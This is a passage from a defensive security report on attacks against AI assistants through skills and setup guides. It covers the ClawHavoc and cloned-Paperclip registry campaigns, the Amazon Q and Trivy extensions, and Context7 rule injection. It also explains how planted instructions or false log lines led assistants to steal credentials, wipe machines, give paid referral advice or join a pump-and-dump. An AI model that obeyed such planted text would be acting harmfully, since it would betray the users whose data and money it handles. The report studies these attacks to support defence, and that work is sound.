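| Thief of an account or signing key | A new version under the publisher's real name | Existing users, especially those with automatic updates | Pinning; approval of updates | New users, who have no trusted version to compare |
| Controller of the host, domain or registry | The guide as delivered | Everyone who downloads from that source | Signatures checked against a key from elsewhere | Guides that nobody signed |
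| Owner of a package or dependency | The download during installation | Whatever the installed code can reach | Pinned dependencies; sandbox | A package that was already hostile when someone pinned it |
| Outsider | Logs, comments and linked pages | Whatever the assistant can do in that session | Treating such text as data; network limits | False information that contains no instruction |
| Publisher promoting a product | Recommendations in the guide | The user's money and freedom to choose | Disclosure; approval of purchases and substitutions | Bias that passes for honest advice |
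| Honest publisher | A wrong or outdated step | Data, working software and security | Package checks; backups; sandbox | Mistakes that only matter on the user's particular machine |

A sandbox helps in more of these cases than the table shows, because it limits the damage whoever caused it. But it does little to prevent biased advice or to protect data the assistant legitimately needs. Checks on a guide's format cover even less. A hostile publisher could satisfy *GuideCheck*, because conformance verifies a guide's form and not its safety.

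### Two of the threats in the log-viewer example

Suppose a thief has the password to the publisher's website and changes only the package name in step 2 of the guide. The developer gives the assistant the correct address, and the page looks as the publisher designed it. The assistant installs the thief's package, which runs under the developer's account and copies the SSH keys and cloud credentials to an outside server.

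Pinning is the control aimed at this threat, but it doesn't help this developer, who has never used the guide and has no earlier hash to compare. It would protect a colleague who pinned the guide last month. Bagmar and Saraf propose a more promising check for this case, which verifies a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. It might still pass a newly registered package with a plausible name and no record of vulnerabilities. The sandbox would then be the main protection, keeping the keys out of reach but not the logs. Even after the publisher recovers the website, the developer has to find out about the theft, remove the package and replace any credentials it could read.

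Suppose the publisher, the page and the package are all genuine, and the attacker is a visitor to the developer's web service. The service logs failed requests, including some text that visitors supply, so the visitor can put a line in the error log without an account on any of the developer's systems. The assistant reads that line in step 4. According to OWASP's project page, OpenClaw fixed a similar flaw in February 2026 that let attackers write to the assistant's own log files, which it consulted when troubleshooting.

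This visitor has much less control than the thief and can't know when or whether an assistant will read the log. The assistant can also follow the same simple rule as a model that scores CVs, and not carry out any instructions it finds there.

The visitor can get round that rule by writing a false error message instead of an instruction. If the message reports that the viewer lacks permission to read a folder, the assistant might decide on its own to open the folder to every user on the machine. The assistant can't ignore the log, because it needs the log to find the fault. It can check the folder's actual permissions before changing anything, and the runtime can require the developer to approve the change. That approval is useful only if the request explains that the only evidence of the fault is a log line that any visitor could have written.

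## What have hostile publishers done?

Most of the hostile publishers that researchers have caught offered skills that looked useful, but the setup instructions had the reader install another program first, and that program was malware. The best-known campaign of this kind hit ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw assistant, at the end of January 2026.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Others followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

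### ClawHavoc, stage by stage

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 skills to one campaign because they used nearly identical tactics. The publishers began by offering things people would search for. About a hundred of the skills were cryptocurrency tools such as wallet trackers, and the rest included YouTube summarisers, stock-price tools and connections to Google Workspace. The documentation was 500–700 lines long and described features and typical uses in detail. Antiy suspects a language model wrote it.

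The attacker put the trap in a section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup", claiming that the skill would not work without a small helper program. The attacker told Windows users to download an archive from GitHub and open it with a password printed in the instructions. The password stopped antivirus scanners from examining the contents. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address while it contacted the attacker's server.

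On a Mac, the server returned a script that downloaded and ran an information stealer. Koi identified it as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent through Telegram for $500–1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, documents, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT found that it also shows a fake dialog box asking for the Mac's password. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) assigns the stealer to a different malware family but describes much the same targets. Windows users received a trojan that could record keystrokes.

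This is the same as the log viewer's step 2, except that the package is worse. Many legitimate skills need a helper program, so the false prerequisite looked like an ordinary step, and the attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in OpenClaw.

The accounts differ on who carried out the step. Antiy describes a trick played on people, an evolution of "ClickFix", in which a page persuades someone to paste a command to solve a supposed problem. But Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same lure as an instruction to the assistant. Either is possible, since an assistant with a terminal can run a command meant for a person. Koi does not report how often one did. The difference affects which controls would have helped, because a person who pastes the command into their own terminal bypasses the assistant's runtime and any approval gate or sandbox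 around it.

Koi found six more malicious skills that did not belong to the main campaign. Three used a similar lure, a fake authentication tool. Two were Polymarket search tools that appeared to work but had a backdoor in the middle of their code, so an ordinary search gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The sixth, a weather skill much like the one in OWASP's example, stole the assistant's access keys with no prerequisite.

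### Why the counts differ

| Who counted | As of (2026) | Result | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | Malicious skills in an audit of the whole registry, 335 of them from ClawHavoc |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven accounts |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in the registry's upload history, from 12 accounts |
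| Koi, updated | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 | Malicious skills found as scanning continued |

Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub is the largest, though not the latest. It includes packages that ClawHub's operators had since removed. Antiy also reported that 3,498 skills remained in the registry, but most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so the two figures do not mean that a third of ClawHub was malicious.

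Koi's two figures are easier to compare. In about two weeks, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the registry nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from 12% to just under 8%.

SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, gave another figure, 472. This appears to be the number of alerts it sent to its clients, so it can't be compared directly with the results of an audit of the registry. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem* covers the firm's warning.

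Dates and removals don't explain all the differences between the counts. OpenSourceMalware attributes 16 skills to one account for which Antiy lists only 10, even though Antiy counted later and included deleted packages. OpenSourceMalware's table of the first 30 packages also marks three as not malicious, and the categories in Koi's post add up to 345 skills, ten more than it attributes to the campaign. These discrepancies suggest that the totals are approximate, but they don't cast doubt on the campaign itself.

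Many of the skills were copies. The busiest account published 28 versions of one "auto-updater", whose names differed only by a few random characters. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages that Antiy counted. The totals therefore mostly measure how much a few people uploaded, and are a poor guide to how many distinct attacks there were or how many people they harmed.

Download figures are a slightly better measure of harm. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account, and Antiy reports 14,285 for 60 packages from another account that were still available when it wrote. But the user or the assistant still had to install the false prerequisite, so a download did not necessarily lead to an infection.

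### What came after ClawHavoc

ClawHub has since removed the early campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious, and has added automatic scanning. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, offered help with the charting site TradingView and used the ClawHavoc lure almost unchanged, including the text-sharing page. The server and the stealer were new. Another skill delivered the original stealer from the original server, more than three months after Koi had made the address public.

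The other two are more unusual because they made money from the assistant's ordinary behaviour. One presented itself as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. The skill required the assistant to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and always to use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the list, and so the advice, at any time. A user could follow the advice, open a genuine bank account and never learn that the recommendation was paid for.

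The other skill had assistants pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token. The publisher bought the token first, at the lowest price, and outsiders could then mistake the assistants' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. It harmed the assistants' users and also used them, without their knowledge, to defraud others.

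### Cloned skills on skills.sh

ClawHavoc's skills were hostile from the day they appeared. In August 2026, researchers described a campaign on another registry, Vercel's skills.sh, in which the skills began as exact copies of legitimate ones. The campaign targeted users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how it unfolded.

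On 2 July, the attacker registered a domain that differed from a plausible Paperclip address by one doubled letter. The same day, they set up a similarly named organisation on GitHub and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it, including its skills. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the copied program around the skills but did not change the skills themselves.

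On 11 July, the attacker made the skills themselves malicious by adding a setup guide to seven folders. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned the assistant against using the genuine package. One step downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent back whatever it found.

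The guide's placement exploited the way assistants load skills. Each main SKILL.md file described a legitimate task and sent the assistant to the setup guide only if Paperclip wasn't running. Some skills referred to another skill, which in turn referred to the guide. A reviewer who read only the first file would have found nothing harmful.

The same attacker also published two ordinary packages in Python's public registry, on 13 and 20 July. Defenders spotted the first within two hours and the second within one. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious and were on its trending list for part of that time. Zenity noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies of the instructions may survive elsewhere.

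By then, the counters for the Paperclip family added up to more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes these as aggregate downloads, not victims. Zenity Labs explains that Vercel counts installs rather than users, that the total adds up several skills that refer to one another, and that nobody knows how many people were affected. Several individual counters stood near 300,000, possibly because installing from the repository added the whole family at once. If so, the number of separate installations would be much closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and even that could include the same person or the same automated build many times.

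An install also did not necessarily lead to theft, because the stealer ran only if the assistant followed the setup guide or something else triggered it, such as installing or using the attacker's version of Paperclip. Someone who had installed a clean copy in the first week was still at risk if their assistant later fetched the new version.

The campaign's skills were clean on skills.sh for only about six days before the attacker changed them, though press accounts present the campaign as patient. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, for instance, reports that the skills collected a solid number of downloads before the change. The list of trending skills on 11 July showed 46,600 installs across six skills, so most of the 1.7 million probably came later. The clean start seems to have mattered mainly because it got the skills listed and ranked.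 TechRadar adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names apparently reserved for later use, which would fit an attacker who expects names to be valuable.

### How a hostile guide gets chosen

Before a guide can do harm, a user or an assistant has to pick it. The easiest way for a publisher to get it picked is to give it a lookalike name. Koi found 29 ClawHavoc skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, some of them simple misspellings. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that posed as the official tool. After ClawHub removed it, a variant with a slightly different name received nearly 100 installs. Publishing dozens of copies also makes a malicious skill more likely to be picked, because someone who searches for a common task sees several entries that lead to the same malware.

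A second way is to look popular. Skills from the busiest ClawHavoc account were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, according to OpenSourceMalware. The Paperclip clones were trending for much of July. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues warn in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that publishers can inflate download counts. It is hard to tell from outside how much of either campaign's popularity was genuine.

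The third way is to write text that ranks well in search. Many registries use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The registry compares the list for the user's query with the list for each skill and puts the closest matches first. Saha and colleagues tested how easily a publisher could exploit this by changing only SKILL.md.

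The study used 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. For each skill, a program wrote a 20-token phrase, about 1% of the length of an average SKILL.md, and added it to the end of the file. It built the phrase by trying many continuations and keeping those that raised the skill's similarity score for the category's query. In the main test, the program had access to the scores but not to the inner workings of the OpenAI embedding model.

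The altered skill outscored its original in 86% of cases, with an average gain of 16%. When ranked against the 20 popular skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. The top-three result is more impressive, because a skill placed at random among about 20 others would reach the top ten roughly half the time but the top three only about 15% of the time.

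The phrases were much less effective when the program had tuned them on a different embedding model from the one the registry used. In the scores-only version of this test, 50% of the altered skills reached the top ten and 14–18% reached the top three, about what chance would give. Phrases tuned with full access to the other model's internals did somewhat better, at about 60% and 24%.

Real registries also consider popularity. Saha et al. approximated ClawHub's ranking with this formula:

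*score = word match + embedding match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)*

One test gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, and they beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Another test simulated newly published skills with no downloads, using the 50 newest on ClawHub for comparison. The altered versions won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after an hour, presumably because their competitors had collected some downloads by then.

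Popularity thus gives some protection against a newcomer with clever wording, but the score uses the logarithm of downloads, which makes that protection easy to overcome. The first 579 downloads add as much to the score as the next 336,000 or so, so a publisher who can fake a few hundred downloads gets most of the benefit.

After the search, the assistant has to choose among the results, and the reworded descriptions that Saha and colleagues tested can also influence that choice. Multiplying their search and selection results would not give a reliable overall chance of success, because the selection test offered only two versions of one skill, while a real search returns many different ones. The campaigns on ClawHub and skills.sh seem to have worked without tuned phrases, since familiar names, bulk uploads and high counters were enough.

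### How common are dangerous skills?

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from a fraction of 1% to more than a third, largely because the surveys count different things.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, before ClawHavoc. After removing duplicates and unsuitable files, they analysed 31,132 with an automatic scanner and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1%. Their definition covers code written to do harm, careless code that someone else could exploit, and patterns that could be dangerous even if the author meant well. They say their scanner cannot reliably distinguish the three.

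A skill counts as vulnerable even if it only installs a package without fixing its version. The log viewer's guide might well be among the 26.1% for that reason, even if its publisher is honest. More seriously, 5.2% of the skills contained patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malicious intent, such as disguised code or the collection of credentials, though they did not establish what the publishers intended. Among security-testing tools, 67.4% of skills had a vulnerability, but such tools often use an attacker's methods for legitimate purposes.

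The scanner's mistakes affect the headline figure less than this definition does. When the researchers compared its results with their own labels, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If these rates hold across the whole collection, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27%. The researchers also had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills are more likely than others to have disappeared.

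A skill is vulnerable if it has a weakness that could lead to harm, and malicious if its publisher intends harm. A registry can ask an honest author to fix a weakness, but it should remove a hostile author's skill and probably the account as well. A malicious skill need not be more vulnerable than an honest one. The cloned Paperclip skills had a hostile publisher while their text was still identical to the original, so checking that text for vulnerabilities could not have revealed the intent.

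A follow-up survey reportedly confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%, which is less than a hundredth of the 26.1% found by the broad scan for weaknesses. The two figures don't contradict each other. Confirmation requires evidence about each skill, so the confirmed count is best read as a minimum, while a scan for weaknesses gives little evidence of how many publishers are hostile.

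Snyk (2026), a company that sells security software, mixed the two kinds of count in a survey of 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. Its headline reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. In the text below, 1,467 is the number of skills (36.82%) with a security flaw of *any* kind, including careless handling of passwords and fetching outside content, which is often a skill's whole purpose. Snyk's table puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, and the company's staff confirmed 76 malicious skills. The headline therefore overstates prompt injection about fourteenfold and malicious skills about nineteenfold.

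Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote a more careful account of the same survey for Snyk. They explain that the less severe categories indicate exposure to risk, not malicious intent. They also report passwords or other secrets in 0.7% of ClawHub's skills, while Snyk's original post reports 10.9%. The post also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection against the problem they are measuring. Koi ended its report by introducing a scanning tool, Snyk recommended its own scanner, and Palo Alto Networks lists a Koi product among those it offers in response to Unit 42's findings. These companies have a commercial reason to prefer high counts, but they also have the staff and data to find these campaigns, and independent researchers were not obviously quicker. Their evidence is strongest where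 others can check it. For example, Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and several other teams described the same lure and server.

The share of bad skills in a sample can also differ from a user's chance of installing one. Unit 42 cites a finding by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads, but a few accounts had filled that sample with copies. Snyk treats the two figures as the same when it warns that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. The 13% would apply to someone who picked skills at random. Snyk's scan of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh found no critical flaws, although five months later the Paperclip clones were trending on the same registry.

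## How can an honest publisher's guide become dangerous?

The publishers in those campaigns were hostile from the start, or close to it. A developer who uses guides only from honest publishers avoids those publishers, but is still exposed to anyone else who can change what the assistant reads or installs.

### Instructions planted in trusted software

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension with an attacker's instructions inside. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code started Amazon's command-line assistant and gave it a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reported that the prompt presented this as a cleaning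 job.

According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the attacker got in through a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions. The project's automated build system held the token, and the attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository. The next release included that code automatically. AWS says a syntax error in the attacker's code kept it from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

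An earlier account makes this look more like a harmful edit from a contributor. AWSInsider describes an AWS bulletin dated 19 July, which reported pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer normally has to accept) to two public repositories. Both accounts may be right, because a pull request can set off an automated build that has access to a token. The choice of control depends on how the harmful code got in. More careful review helps if a maintainer accepted a bad edit, but not if a token can commit code without a reviewer. If it can, the publisher needs to cut the token's permissions and have a person approve the contents of each release.

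Something similar happened to Trivy, Aqua's vulnerability scanner. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* reports that attackers used a stolen token to take over the project's GitHub repository. On 27 and 28 February 2026, they published two altered versions of Trivy's editor extension on OpenVSX, an extension registry. The added code looked for AI assistants already on the developer's machine, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, and gave them instructions in ordinary language. *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, by Van der Zee and Burckhardt, explains that the code ran these assistants in highly permissive modes, told them to inspect the system, and could have them save the results to a new GitHub repository. OpenVSX removed both versions on 28 February. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability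 database, advises anyone who used the affected extension to remove it immediately.

Neither extension was a guide, but both delivered instructions to an assistant through software that the developer had good reason to trust.

### A documentation service that relayed anyone's instructions

Context7 is closer to the log viewer's case. It is a service, run by the company Upstash, that gives assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Library owners could add "Custom Rules" to help assistants interpret their documentation, and the service passed these rules on unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that researchers at Noma Labs showed how an attacker could register a new library with a GitHub account, put harmful instructions in its rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. In the demonstration,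 the assistant searched for files containing passwords, sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled and then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup.

This attacker would be a hostile publisher using an honest service. Honest library owners also had reason to worry, because someone who stole an owner's account could presumably have edited that library's rules in the same way. The developer would have seen only a routine documentation request to a familiar tool.

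Noma Labs reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and on 23 February Upstash deployed a fix that cleans the rules before passing them on. Nobody has found evidence of a real attack. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists a medium rating of 6.4 out of 10 from the company VulnCheck.

### Addresses that change hands

An attacker can take over a guide's address without stealing anything if the publisher gives it up while people still use it. If the log viewer's publisher lets its domain expire, an attacker can register it and put a different guide at the same address, and links in old tutorials and chat messages will lead to the new guide.

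Repository names can change hands too. When someone renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects its repositories' old addresses to the new ones. But someone else may be able to register the old account name and take over an old address by creating a repository with the same name. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have had enough downloads, which leaves less popular ones exposed.

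Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, checked 238,180 skills for this weakness and found 121 whose registry entries led to seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over. To test this, they registered the abandoned account names themselves, and they have kept them so that nobody else can use them. The vulnerable skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The problem is small so far, but the count is probably too low because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars.

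Holzbauer and colleagues compared how registries distribute files. Skills.sh sends users to GitHub, so anyone who takes over a name there can change what those users download. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which largely prevents this, and the researchers recommended that the other registries do the same. A registry that hosts copies still has to manage its own names. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) warns against releasing a deleted name after a fixed period, such as 90 days, because an attacker then knows exactly when to claim it.

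### The gap between checking and use

Suppose the developer reads and approves the log viewer's guide on Monday, and the assistant fetches the page again on Thursday. The assistant follows Thursday's text, which may differ from what the developer approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls one of the root causes it identifies "checked once, trusted forever". For skills, the runtime checks a package's signature at installation and relies on that result whenever the assistant uses the skill.

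A link widens the gap because the linked text can change while the guide stays the same. Step 5 of the log viewer's guide sends the assistant to a troubleshooting page. Whoever controls that page on Thursday can write instructions that the developer has never seen and that a registry could not have examined when the publisher submitted the guide. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR claims to have reached about 26,000 assistants in a harmless demonstration that relied on changing a linked page after review.

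Automatic updates have the same effect on the guide itself. According to *Skills registry threat models*, a skill's "version" is usually whatever is in the publisher's main branch when it is downloaded. Many runtimes also update skills at startup without asking for approval again, even if the new version requests more access. A skill that needed no passwords in its first release can request a cloud access key in a minor update, and the earlier approval still applies because the runtime attached it to the skill's name.

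The direct remedy is to check again just before use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests countermeasures for assistants, including one that rewrites the user's request so that the assistant confirms the current state immediately before acting. This helps if a setting has changed since the assistant last looked, but an assistant that rereads an altered guide sees only what the attacker wrote. To detect the alteration, the runtime needs a record of the approved text to compare with the current guide.

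The assistant could also change a guide after approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore proposes that a skill cannot change during a session once the runtime has loaded it. If the assistant tries to edit the file, a person has to approve the edit, and the new version needs verification before the next session.

### Guides that lead to other guides

The setup steps in the skills.sh clones were one or two files away from the file a reviewer would read first. Honest skills have the same structure. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 8.92% depended on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on external services. Skills rarely declare these dependencies in a standard form, so the researchers wrote a program to recover them from the skills' text and code.

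Most of what a skill brings in this way doesn't appear in its own file. About 72% of the packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73% of those from Python's registry came in through another skill. Between 60% and 78% of the dependencies on security-relevant skills, which are not necessarily malicious, were also indirect, so a reviewer who read only the first skill would have missed them. Names are a poor guide to what the assistant will load, because 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other.

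A smaller audit suggests that even a skill's own folder is hard to review completely. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), and 526 of them came with additional files. Only 21 of those 526 had text that mentioned every file by its path. In 67 skills, at least one link led outside the skill's folder.

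In their example of how such a chain can fail, a user authorises a payment skill to pay one vendor, and that skill uses a second skill to make the bank transfer. The runtime then fetches a newer version of the second skill that changes the recipient. A check on the payment skill would still pass because the skill and its signature haven't changed.

### Pinning a guide by its hash

The runtime can check a guide against the approved text by storing only the text's hash, a short value computed from a file of any length. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single letter of the file changes the value completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same value.

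Pinning means fixing a guide or package to one exact version, usually by its hash. For the log viewer, it would work like this:

1. The developer saves the guide, reads the saved copy and approves it.
2. The runtime computes the copy's hash and records it in a lockfile, a list of the exact versions in use.
3. Before the assistant follows the guide again, the runtime downloads it and computes the hash of what arrived.
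4. If the two values differ, the runtime stops and asks for a new review.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that does much the same for assistants' instruction files and aborts an installation if the hashes differ. The check works best on a plain text file, because a web page that displays today's date would fail it whenever the date changed.

An attacker who can edit the lockfile can replace the hash as well as the guide. The example lockfile in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* includes an overall hash of its entries, but the attacker can recompute that too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* instead uses an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, which helps as long as the key isn't stored somewhere the attacker can read.

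*Skills registry threat models* explains that skill lockfiles typically record a skill's name and version but no hash, although the registry has often already computed one. If the name later passes to someone else, such a lockfile will accept the new owner's file.

Pinning the guide also leaves its links and packages free to change. Zhu and Wang propose one value that covers everything a skill relies on. Simplified, it is:

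*overall hash = H(hash of the main skill, sorted hashes of all parts, sorted hashes of all connections between parts)*

H is the hash function. The hash covers the connections because the same parts can be safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another, for instance if a skill starts a package directly instead of through a sandbox. The runtime recomputes the hash just before any consequential action and, if it has changed, blocks the action or requests new authorisation.

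For the log viewer, the overall hash would cover the guide, the package, its dependencies and the troubleshooting page. It couldn't cover the error log, which is supposed to change. Online services are also difficult to cover, because the user can't hash a program on someone else's server. Zhu and Wang write, "A stable URL does not prove an unchanged backend." Their guarantees assume that the system has found every dependency, which the surveys suggest is hard. They have tested a reference version on 40 prepared scenarios, but not with real assistants.

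### A hash through a second channel

Pinning can't protect first-time users, because they have no earlier copy to compare. The publisher can help them by posting the guide's hash on a separate site, since a thief who can change the guide page could also change a hash on that page. Suppose the log viewer's publisher posts the hash in the project's GitHub release notes, under an account with a different password. If a thief who has only the website password changes the package name in step 2, the page's hash will no longer match the one on GitHub.

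The developer has to find the second channel independently, because the thief can change any link on the altered page. The check also fails if the thief has both passwords, or if the publisher's build system updates both channels automatically.

After the Amazon Q incident, AWS published the SHA-256 hash of the bad version in its security bulletin. Customers could use the hash to find copies of that exact file on their systems, even renamed ones. A modified copy would have a different hash, so AWS also told customers to update any derivative versions.

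### Signatures and transparency logs

With a signature, the developer doesn't need a new hash for every version. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one. To sign the log viewer's guide, the publisher's software computes the guide's hash and signs that hash with the private key. The developer's runtime uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file it received. If a thief alters the page without the private key, the check fails.

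An attack on a signed file succeeds if the thief has the publisher's signing key or if the publisher is hostile, because a signature proves only whose key signed the file, not what the file will do. The developer also has to get the genuine public key from a trustworthy place, which is the second-channel problem again, though it arises once rather than at every release.

Sigstore, a widely used signing system, removes the need for a long-lived private key that a thief could steal. In the procedure that *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes, the publisher logs in through an existing identity, such as a GitHub build account, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log called Rekor. Users check the log instead of managing a list of trusted keys. But a thief who controls the publisher's account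 or build system can still get a valid certificate. Rekor also doesn't record which registry distributed the file, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the developer got it from the right registry.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can change or remove without being detected. Its hashes depend on earlier entries, so changing an old entry would produce hashes that conflict with those outsiders have already saved. The Go programming language has such a log for its packages, so users' software detects when a publisher or download server changes the contents of a published version. *Skills registry threat models* reports that skill registries rarely or never have an equivalent.

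With such a log, a thief could not replace version 2 of the log viewer's guide with an altered file also labelled version 2. The thief could still publish a version 3, and the log would record it like any other. Discovery would then depend on the publisher watching the log and noticing a release it didn't make.

Build provenance adds a record of how a file was built. Under SLSA, a common framework for such records, it includes who built the file, the build instructions and the hashes of its dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). This would have helped in one of the two extension attacks. The altered Trivy versions contained code that was not in the public repository, as van der Zee and Burckhardt note, so comparing the release with its source would have exposed them. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker's code was in the official repository and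 went out in an official release, so an accurate build record would not have revealed a problem.

The table shows how the four checks would work for the log viewer if the developer applied them only to the guide.

| What goes wrong | Hash pinned earlier | Hash from a second channel | Signature | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with the website password rewrites step 2 | Detects it | Detects it, even on first use | Detects it | Detects it if the version number is unchanged |
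| A thief with the signing account releases a new version | Keeps the old version in use | Detects it only if the thief can't post there | Misses it | Records it, so the publisher may notice |
| The linked troubleshooting page changes | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The package changes but keeps its name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The publisher is hostile or made a mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

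The developer can mitigate the problems in the third and fourth rows by also pinning the page and the package. Checking for alterations will not help with the last row.

### When a pinned version needs a fix

Pinning keeps out good changes along with bad ones. A developer who had pinned version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension would have kept the attacker's code after Amazon released a clean version. More often, a publisher fixes an ordinary vulnerability in a package, and users who pinned the old version remain exposed until they review the new one. If the review takes weeks, pinning may well do more harm than good.

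Some package managers try to get both benefits with a cooldown, a delay of 24 to 72 hours before users' software accepts a new release. This gives researchers time to find a malicious version before most people install it. A 72-hour cooldown would have outlasted the Trivy attack, which lasted about a day. It would probably have been too short for the Amazon Q attack. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July, although the bulletin that AWSInsider describes suggests AWS knew of a problem by the 19th. It would also have been too short for the skills.sh clones, which went unnoticed for weeks. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes unless the user can make exceptions.

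Pinning is still a sensible default for guides, because users who review a change before accepting it at least know that the guide has changed. They can focus the review on new packages, new outside addresses and requests for more access. Users also need to know when a pinned version becomes unsafe. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill package managers offer an audit command that warns about vulnerable dependencies, including indirect ones. The log viewer's developer could then leave the guide pinned for months and still learn within days that the package in step 2 needs replacing.

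## What untrusted material enters while a sound guide is being carried out?

Even if the log viewer's guide is correct, pinned and free of hostile packages, the assistant will read text from strangers while following it. Installation depends on the state of the machine, which the publisher can't know in advance, so the guide has to tell the assistant to inspect it. Step 4 tells the assistant to read an error log that any visitor to the developer's web service can add text to.

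### Where strangers' text comes in

Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in 2023. *SkillShield* (2026) recounts that they showed hostile outside content could make real applications extract data or run unauthorised commands. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Text in a package's documentation or a project's description, much like the material in step 2, could make Copilot run an attacker's commands during routine work.

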